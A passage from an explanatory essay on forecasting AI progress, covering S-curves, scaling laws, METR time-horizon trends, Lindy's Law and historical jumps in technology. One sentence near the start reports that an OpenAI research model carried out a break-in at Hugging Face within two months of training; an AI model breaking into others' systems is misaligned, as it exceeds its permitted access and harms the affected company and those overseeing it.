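Forecasting a single severe attack requires knowing when a dangerous capability leaves its developer's control, what skill and materials an attacker would still lack, and what share of likely targets have protected themselves. The date can be roughly estimated for cyberattacks. If AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months holds, open-weight models would match a closed model released in April 2026 at some point between August and November. Biology has no comparable estimate, because the one large laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old.

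An adoption curve is almost useless for forecasting what happens inside the companies that build AI. OpenAI's research model went from its first training runs to the break-in at Hugging Face within about two months, and it had no outside users during that time.

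## Why performance levels off, and how new methods restart it

A technology's performance can also follow an S-curve, for reasons unrelated to how many people use it. In his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, the McKinsey consultant Richard Foster plotted performance against companies' research effort. At first most experiments fail, so a lot of work brings little improvement. Progress quickens once researchers know what works, and slows again as the technology nears a physical limit.

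Murray's MIT lecture *Technology Dynamics* (2008) gives the example of phthalic anhydride, a chemical used in paints and plastics. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at several companies spent about 100 person-years on making it more efficiently from naphthalene, and performance improved steadily. Another 70 person-years up to 1972 achieved little, and progress eventually stopped. The raw material set the limit. A naphthalene molecule has ten carbon atoms and phthalic anhydride has eight, so even a perfect process wastes two. A pound of naphthalene can yield about 1.2 pounds of the product, which is heavier because it takes up oxygen. A pound of orthoxylene, which has eight carbon atoms, can yield about 1.4 pounds. But orthoxylene cost too much for much commercial use until oil refiners began producing more of it in the early 1960s.

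Foster plots performance against effort, and a plot against time can look quite different. Murray shows that the amount of data a disk drive could store per square inch rose by a steady 34% a year from 1970 to 1989, with no S-curve. Plotted against engineering effort, the same data show rising returns. If effort grows fast enough, performance can also rise steadily over time even though each additional unit of effort achieves less.

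### Why firms misjudge the limit

The disk-drive data come from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who asked in two 1992 papers whether managers could use S-curves to plan. He found that firms using the same component, such as the ferrite head that reads and writes data, reached the flat part of the curve at very different levels of performance. A forecast can cause the plateau it predicts, because a firm that expects a technology to mature moves its engineers to the next one, and the old one then stops improving. Firms that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over those that kept refining the old ones.

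In the second paper of *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, Christensen (1992) showed that newcomers did have an advantage when the whole design changed. Disk drives shrank from 14 inches to 8 and then to 5.25. The smaller drives initially stored less, so they looked inferior to established customers' eyes, but they suited smaller computers. A manager who plotted only storage capacity would have missed the demand for them.

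### The airspeed record

Several S-curves can add up to a longer rise, as the official airspeed record illustrates.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet with afterburner | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet working partly as a ramjet | 3,331 |
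| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71A | Jet working partly as a ramjet | 3,530 |

Propeller aircraft were already close to their limit in 1939, because propellers lose efficiency as the blade tips approach the speed of sound. Thirty years later, the pilot Darryl Greenamyer beat the piston-engine speed record by only 22 km/h. By then, jets had more than quadrupled the overall record.

The first jet airspeed record gave little sign of how much jets would eventually raise speeds. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts the record's average growth at about 26 km/h a year until the mid-1950s. The first jet record came six years after the previous record and added less than nine years' worth of progress at that rate. A decade into the jet age, the Fairey Delta 2 added 19 years' worth in one flight, and from then until 1965 the record grew by about 208 km/h a year.

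The last two record holders had jet engines that sent some of their air directly to the afterburner at high speed. This made them work partly like ramjets, which have no compressor because the aircraft's own speed compresses the air. The 1976 record still stands, although a faster aircraft is physically possible. The rocket-powered X-15 flew at about 7,270 km/h in 1967, but that didn't count because a bomber had carried it into the air. Unlike the limit on propeller aircraft, which was physical, this plateau seems to come from a lack of money and demand. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander attributes it partly to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better.

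The length of a plateau is a poor guide to whether it will end, as other cases collected by AI Impacts illustrate. The altitude record for manned flight did not rise for 16 years from 1935, then rose again. The fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and had not resumed improving when the data ended in 1970. Steam power plants stopped becoming more efficient for five years from 1933 and again from 1943, and improvement resumed both times. Another pause began in 1960. In 1965, an engineer would have had some reason to expect another recovery, but none came before the data ended in 1970.

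### Ceilings that belong to the test

Phthalic anhydride stopped improving because chemistry left no more material to convert. A score on a test stops improving at 100% because the test has no more questions. To see what this does to a graph, suppose that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability, θ, and the difficulty of the problems, b:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

This is the logistic formula with ability in place of time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a similar link between ability and score. If ability rises by the same amount every month, the score still follows an S-curve over time.

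FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. Solving the formula for θ − b gives −2.94 for the first score and 3.70 for the second, a rise of 6.65 units in about 14 months. The scores between those dates in the table are calculated by assuming a steady rise in θ − b and are not actual results.

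| Months since July 2025 | Ability relative to difficulty | Score (%) | Gain over two months (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 5 | – |
| 2 | −1.99 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | −1.04 | 26 | 14 |
| 6 | −0.09 | 48 | 22 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 70 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 86 | 16 |
| 12 | 2.76 | 94 | 8 |
| 14 | 3.70 | 98 | 4 |

In this example, growth in ability never slowed, but anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress was fastest in early 2026 and had nearly stopped by September.

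The actual comparison is less exact because the problems changed. The first score used the original 50 problems, and the second used 43, after Epoch had corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys lower scores, so some of the rise may come from the corrections. Scores near the maximum are also less precise. At the table's pace, going from 41 correct answers to 42 would equal about a month and a half of progress, so one lucky guess could look like a real advance. Epoch has declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

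The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that one can't take exponential curves fitted to percentage scores completely seriously, because the scores can't exceed 100%. Researchers need a harder test, or a measure with no maximum, to find out whether ability has reached a limit.

### The price of each improvement

AI does have real diminishing returns, and researchers have measured them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. A common form is

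L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the error and C is the number of calculations used in training. E is the part of the error that no amount of computing removes, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Results that DeepMind published in 2022 imply that α is about 0.15 when developers balance the size of the model against the amount of text.

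Doubling C then multiplies the avoidable error, the part above E, by 2^(−0.15), or about 0.90. Cutting that error by another 10% therefore takes about twice the computing of the previous model.

| Computing used in training | Avoidable error left (%) | Fall from the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 71 | 29 |
| 100 | 50 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 10 |

This curve flattens from the start when plotted against effort, but it has looked much better when plotted against time because developers have increased their effort exponentially. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, the avoidable error falls by about 20% every year. Better methods help too. Epoch also estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given error halved roughly every eight months.

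The formula predicts how well a model guesses text, but nobody has an equally reliable formula for whether the model can do an accountant's job. A small fall in error might bring a useful new skill or none.

### Money, power, chips and data

Developers can keep this up only as long as they can keep multiplying their inputs. Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results of 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. At that growth rate, the total would reach $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of annual American economic output. Not all of this money goes to AI, but the calculation suggests that spending growth will have to slow before 2030 unless AI itself makes the economy much larger.

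Electricity limits how quickly companies can build AI data centers. In September 2026 Epoch ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. If the largest site doubled in size every year, it would need about 15 gigawatts in 2030. That is only about 3% of average American electricity use, but power plants and grid connections take years to build.

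The supply of chips was still growing fast in 2026. Fortune reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July, 106% more than a year earlier. The number of chips may have grown more slowly, since revenue also depends on prices. In 2024 Epoch researchers examined power, chips, data and the delays inside very large computer clusters, and concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. They expected power and chips to be the tightest limits. By the formula above, such a run would cut the avoidable error to a quarter of GPT-4's.

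Data may run short sooner. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can reuse text or have models generate new training material. Generated material works best when a computer can check the answers. Alexander observes that researchers keep getting past such "data walls", but that forecasters don't know how long this will continue.

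### Training models to reason

By late 2024, many people in the industry thought that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, was bringing smaller gains than before. That December, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as we know it would end because there was only one internet to learn from.

OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 in September. The company made it by training a pretrained model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This taught o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think, so developers had two new ways to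 improve performance by using more computing power.

Progress then sped up on most measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

Unlike the jet engine, which replaced the propeller, reasoning training builds on pretraining, so improvements in either still help. Pretraining may also have had more room to improve than it seemed. In November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, attributed Gemini 3 to improvements in both pretraining and later training, and said he saw no walls ahead. He had a product to promote, but the disk-drive firms Christensen studied were often wrong about the limits of their technology.

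Reasoning training may also have a limit. The 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer that uses 1% of its computing for reasoning training can increase that amount fiftyfold by moving resources from elsewhere. Once the share reaches 50%, the amount can at most double unless the total budget grows. Epoch's capabilities index had not shown this slowdown by September 2026, when it was still rising at about 14 points a year. METR's current tasks can't show whether growth has slowed, because time horizons now exceed what they can measure.

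### Two models of stacked curves

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modelled successive waves of AI methods as the sum of three logistic curves, which they fitted to the cumulative number of famous AI systems since 1950. The curves have midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024, and ceilings of 15, 63 and about 1,665 systems. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI is now developing at its fastest and will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts another wave.

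The curve fits the data very closely, but the data are a count of systems. A chess program from the 1950s and a chatbot from 2023 each add one to the total. If a few companies released fewer but much better models, the curve would flatten while capability rose. Their cross-check, a count of AI papers, has the same weakness. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted S-curves to METR's time horizons, which at least measure capability.

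The data also end in 2023, before the third wave's estimated midpoint, so they contain little information about the ceiling. Jin and colleagues' separate curves for systems from universities, from industry and from collaborations between the two show the problem. Their third-wave midpoints fall between 2017 and 2022, all earlier than the midpoint for the total, and their ceilings add up to about 1,190, compared with 1,665 for the total. Systems from other sources would have to explain the difference.

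A rival formula, which financial researchers use to describe bubbles, fits the total almost equally well. In it, growth accelerates toward a critical date, with ever faster swings along the way. It explains 99.95% of the variation, compared with 99.96% for the three waves, and a standard score that penalises extra parameters is nearly identical for both (168.9 and 168.6, where lower is better). The three waves match the small numbers of the early decades better. But since two formulas that imply such different futures can both describe the past, the good fit is little reason to trust the date of the plateau.

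Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, instead model how technologies help one another. Each technology has a level of development y and a ceiling u:

dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/u)

du/dt = σ × (sum of the gaps between its neighbours' levels and y), or zero if that sum is negative

The first line is the logistic growth equation again. In the second line, σ sets how strongly progress in related technologies raises the ceiling. In Roman and Bertolotti's simulations, each of ten technologies is linked to about five others. A stalled technology starts to grow again when related ones get ahead of it. They compare this with computer processors, whose speed levelled off before designs with several cores brought new growth.

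In the model, technologies that grow quickly on their own surprisingly stall earlier and at a lower level, because a technology's ceiling rises only while the technology is behind its neighbours on balance. A slow technology stays behind for longer and gains more room, so it can later overtake the leaders and raise their ceilings in turn. Fast technologies close the gaps before their ceilings have risen much. Roman and Bertolotti see this as an argument for sharing knowledge, but the argument depends on the assumption that only neighbours can raise a ceiling. The equations leave out research teams whose own discoveries open up new possibilities.

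They then add supply, demand and investment. When investors respond strongly to demand that companies have met, supply overshoots, demand falls and investment collapses. Linking many technologies makes such cycles possible at lower rates of investment. It also makes them chaotic, so two simulations that start almost identically soon differ completely. Demand eventually collapses to zero, which resembles an "AI winter", a period such as the late 1980s when funding and interest dried up.

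Roman and Bertolotti chose their numbers to illustrate these patterns, not to fit data from the AI industry. They compare the booms and busts with trading in digital collectibles based on how the graphs look, and they don't claim that another AI winter is inevitable. Their model shows how a bust could happen without any technical limit, but it can't predict how likely a bust is or when it would happen. Because the model is chaotic, a long-range forecast would require near-perfect knowledge of the starting point, even if the equations were exact.

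An investment bust would slow AI by slowing the growth in computing, which the scaling laws link to lower error. Suppose investors held training spending flat and each dollar bought 35% more computing every year. The avoidable error would then fall by a little over 4% a year instead of 20%, not counting gains from better methods. On a graph of capability, this would look much like a method reaching its limit, even though more money could restart progress.

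## Whether an inflection point can be seen in advance

Limits on money, data or methods would each bend the curve of AI capability sooner or later, and forecasters would like to see the bend coming. The logistic formula makes this difficult. Well before the midpoint, exp(−r(t − t0)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula becomes

y(t) ≈ K × exp(r(t − t0)) = (K × exp(−r × t0)) × exp(r × t)

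The ceiling K and the midpoint t0 now appear only in the first factor, which is a single number. Early data can determine that number and the growth rate r, but not K and t0 separately, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same number.

If E is the value of this exponential and K is the ceiling, the exact value of the logistic curve is y = E / (1 + E/K). When E is 10, y is 9.1 with a ceiling of 100 and 9.9 with a ceiling of 1,000. The gap between the logistic curve and the exponential grows slowly at first. If E doubles every four months, the logistic curve is 11% below the exponential a year before the inflection point, 20% below it eight months before, and 50% below it at the inflection point.

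Measurements of AI are often less precise than that. Lee reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours for a 50% success rate, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The lower bound is 58% below the estimate, and a logistic curve does not fall that far below the exponential until about two months after its inflection point.

The trend across many models can be estimated more precisely than the time horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. Errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but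 one that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias of the second kind, which would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

### METR's series

The table shows five of METR's estimates, as Lee rounds them.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
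| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

In its original study of March 2025, METR fitted an exponential curve to the horizon, with a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The curve explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had been about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025.

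METR has also changed how it measures these horizons. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. GPT-5's estimate still rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models, which changes the slope of the trend.

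### A sigmoid through the same data

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They used METR's results for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had written that a sigmoid fitted to its data would place the inflection point far in the future. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

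An inflection point in June implies a ceiling not much above four and a half hours. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. This curve follows the data closely and was lower in June than in August, when GPT-5 came out with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in the data they used.

They also proposed a second model, in which a horizon h is the product of two abilities:

h = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

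Here "base" is what a model can do without reasoning at length, and "reasoning" is zero unless developers have trained the model to reason. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ1 and γ2 are constants that weight them. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

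Their theorem explains how a product of S-curves can look exponential. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and multiply k such curves whose inflection points are spaced α apart, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Ge and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, f grows like exp(kx) before time zero. From then until the last inflection point, it approximately follows exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), and afterwards it stays between 1/4 and 1. This happens because the percentage growth rates of multiplied quantities add up. Each component grows at a rate of about 1 until its inflection point and then nearly stops. With three components, the total growth rate starts at 3 and falls to 2, then 1, then almost zero.

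The growth rate in the theorem can therefore only fall, whereas the horizons in the table above grew faster after 2024. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because it adds reasoning as a new factor in 2024. But the final plateau is an assumption in both versions, since every component has a ceiling and no further component is added. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, a question they leave to people who know the field.

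### Minutes or logarithms

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between fitted and measured horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error | What the fit was meant to match |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | The horizon itself |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoid | 204 | Success on individual tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | The logarithm of the horizon |
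| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 | Success on individual tasks |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | Success on individual tasks |

A spline is a flexible curve made of joined polynomial pieces. The single sigmoid looks far better than METR's exponential, but it is the only curve in the table that was chosen to make this error small. The model with two exponentials, in the last row, shows how much that matters. It turns into METR's curve when γ2 is close to zero, so it could have achieved an error of about 340, but its error was more than eight times that because it was fitted to a different objective.

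Measuring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes when METR measured 4, and misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10%. The squared error is 16 for GPT-4 and 188 for GPT-5, so minimizing the total error will bring the curve closer to GPT-5 even if it moves further from GPT-4. If errors are measured in logarithms instead, the factor-of-two error for GPT-4 counts about 50 times as much as the 10% error for GPT-5. A sigmoid fitted in minutes is in effect fitted to the last handful of points, and so few points over about a year can easily look straight.

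Logarithms are better here because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. A ten-minute error would be trivial for Opus 4.6 but huge for GPT-3.5.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that the comparison is unfair because the curves minimise different errors, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible and present their own result as a competing hypothesis rather than a forecast.

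### What the next models did

METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint by Ge and colleagues. On the enlarged set of tasks, where GPT-5 has a horizon of about 3 hours, the single sigmoid's ceiling would be about 6 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, although its confidence interval reaches down to 5. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which ruled out the single sigmoid as a forecast.

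METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 3 hours would have given 6 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview. The model of base and reasoning, which was supposed to match that exponential until July, was too low for the same reason. The new results therefore show that growth had sped up, not that METR had the right formula.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that the tasks behind the original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, few remain that could set an upper bound on its ability. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

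Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse at tasks requiring judgment. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The continued growth is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026 for tasks that a computer can check. Models' judgment may follow a different curve, and METR has only begun to measure it.

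Other exponential forecasts have also been too cautious. Researchers measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning and fitted a trend to data up to April 2026. Their median forecast was that the time horizon for such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, more than a year before that date, they put OpenAI's new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. A METR employee made predictions for 2026 in January and a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), judged those about software engineering much too conservative.

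### Plateaus announced too early

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, published after the Opus 4.6 result, ranks the fit by Ge and colleagues first in a "hall of fame" of misidentified sigmoids. Forecasts of solar power in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* rank second. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra charted successive editions against actual installations. The forecasts showed new installations levelling off, but they kept growing year after year. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates rank third, because they repeatedly showed the decline about to ease while it continued at the same pace. Alexander allows that South Korea's birth rate may finally have levelled off, but the UN had been expecting this for years.

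These cases show that "it must level off eventually" is a poor reason to expect levelling off now. Alexander picked them because the forecasts had failed, so they don't show how often forecasts of a plateau fail. The energy agency's projections were also scenarios built on assumptions about government policy, not curves fitted to past data. Extrapolation can also fail. From 1956 to 1965 the airspeed record rose from 1,822 to 3,331 km/h, or by about 168 km/h a year. An analyst who extended that line would have expected about 5,200 km/h in 1976, when the record was 3,530.

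Alexander advises understanding the process behind a trend if possible, as an epidemiologist can by estimating how many people are still susceptible. Otherwise, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably go on for about as long as it has already lasted. Applied to AI progress since 2019, it suggests that the trend will last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

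The 22% follows from one assumption, that the observer has come upon the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose the trend has lasted a years and will last T years in total. The fraction already over, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend has at least s years left if a/T is no more than a/(a + s), so

P(at least s more years) = a / (a + s)

With a = 7 and s = 2, the probability is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance of an earlier end is 22%. The probability is one half when s equals a, which gives the rule of thumb. The rule can only describe the median remaining time, because the average under this formula is infinite.

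The formula is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. With a different exponent, the probability becomes (a / (a + s)) raised to that exponent. A higher exponent means long-lived trends are rarer. The table gives the chance that the trend ends within two years of 2026.

| Start of the trend | Exponent 0.5 (%) | Exponent 1 (%) | Exponent 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 6 | 13 | 23 |
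| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 10 | 18 | 33 |
| 2019, the usual start of the "scaling era" | 12 | 22 | 40 |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 29 | 50 | 75 |

Alexander admits that the 2019 date is somewhat arbitrary and wonders what a Pareto distribution means for AI. The rule's answers range from 6% to 75%, depending mostly on the assumptions that went into it. The right start date depends on which trend is being forecast. An early date suits the question of whether AI will keep improving at all, and the last row suits the question of whether it will keep up the pace since 2024. The recent pace could have an even chance of continuing while slower progress has a good chance of continuing for a decade.

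Lindy's Law also leaves out what people do know, such as the limits on how long spending on data centers can keep growing at its current pace. It is mainly useful for challenging confident claims in either direction. Anyone who is sure that AI will stall by 2028 needs a reason beyond the shape of curves in general, and Alexander asks such people to show their model of data centers and algorithmic improvements.

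### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's November 2026 objection to the time horizon relied on data that OpenAI and Google had published about how AI performs in their employees' work. He compared the horizons in that data, at an 80% success rate, with those that METR's trend would imply for the same models, which he took from a reconstruction based on Epoch Capabilities Index scores. The reconstructed horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The corresponding ratios for *AI 2027*, an influential scenario by Kokotajlo and others, were 111 and 114. For the best model available on 1 September, the reconstruction gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

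The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction that METR never measured, but the gap is far too wide for errors in the reconstruction alone to explain. Some of it comes from METR's use of self-contained, easily checked tasks. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. The human times also come from contractors who were new to the task, so an employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much faster. Nathan Witkin adds, in *Against the METR graph*, that few of the tasks penalize mistakes or involve other people.

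Naam also argues that internal horizons are growing much more slowly than the charts predict. Whether they are depends heavily on the success rate used to define the horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two rates, as METR does for its own tasks, gives an estimate of the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

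| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 |

This rough calculation uses only two rates per date and extends the curves to tasks shorter than those in the data, but its 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon barely moved. This is because agents had become much better at long tasks but were still not reliable at short ones, so success depended less on task length in October than it had in March.

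Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argues that a 50% success rate is too low a standard for most practical work. His objection holds for an unattended agent that books payments, but less so for a programmer who can check each result in five minutes and discard the bad ones. The 50% horizon is therefore more useful for spotting growth in capability, while the 80% horizon is closer to what a firm needs before it stops checking.

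Naam's critics objected that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible for anyone, removing them would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 34, which closes little of a gap of more than a hundredfold. The objection about Anthropic is harder to assess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's finding that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

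Naam makes a strong case against reading a METR horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over. However, his data are not evidence of an inflection point, because success rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, as one would expect on the steep part of a curve.

### Early signs of a slowdown

Because a bend appears so late in capability scores, forecasters have reason to watch the inputs to AI development. Companies announce data centers and order chips a year or more before the models trained on them appear. If growth in the computing used for training fell below four- or fivefold a year, the scaling laws would imply smaller gains to come, even while new models were still setting records.

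A rise in the computing needed for each gain could also reveal a slowdown, even while progress looks steady. If training computing grows 4.5-fold a year and the time horizon doubles whenever computing doubles, the horizon doubles every 5.5 months. If each doubling of the horizon came to require three times the computing, it would take 8.8 months at the same growth rate. A developer could keep the horizon doubling every 5.5 months by raising spending faster, and the slowdown would then be visible only in the spending.

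The public figures aren't yet sufficient for this test. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents came to $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Higher spending alone doesn't show diminishing returns, because people also use a tool more when it improves. A better indicator would be the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI's success rates don't come from a fixed set, and the company warns that employees may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

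A third sign would be several measures slowing together. If one score flattens, it may only mean that the test has no hard questions left. If tests far from their maximum slowed within the same few months, a common cause would be more likely. That had not happened by November 2026. The same article reports that the best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024. METR still found exponential growth on checkable tasks. But agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely largely on well-specified problems.

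Even a sharp slowdown would take time to recognise. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, the horizon after six months would be about 40% below the old trend. It would take ten months for the shortfall to reach 58%, which is how far the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 lies below its estimate. Comparing several models could reveal the slowdown sooner, though introducing a new set of tasks partway through could delay its recognition.

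## Sudden jumps in capability

Capability could also depart from its trend upward, in a jump that gives nobody time to prepare. To find out how often technologies have jumped, researchers at AI Impacts studied the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other inventions. They measure a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

size = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the last value

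AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example of measuring a jump in years of progress. A quantity that had been rising by 2 a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. The rise of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. By this measure, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up the lost ground at once has no discontinuity.

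The number of years of progress that a jump represents depends on the shape of the earlier trend. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. On these rounded figures, the jump equals about 5,600 years of progress if the earlier growth was exponential, but 3 million years if it was linear. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* assumes exponential growth and, with more exact data, estimates about 7,000 years.

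### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a deliberate search for jumps. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a reward for good examples and by searching the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. They investigated 38 trends for which they could find data, and 20 of these contained at least one jump equivalent to ten or more years' progress. They found 88 such jumps in all, 39 of them equivalent to more than a century's progress.

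Many of the 88 jumps came from sparse or erratic data, where almost any new point would look surprising, so a researcher judged which ones clearly broke an established trend. Ten events produced jumps that met this standard and were equivalent to more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

| Event | Quantity that jumped | Size (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
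| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
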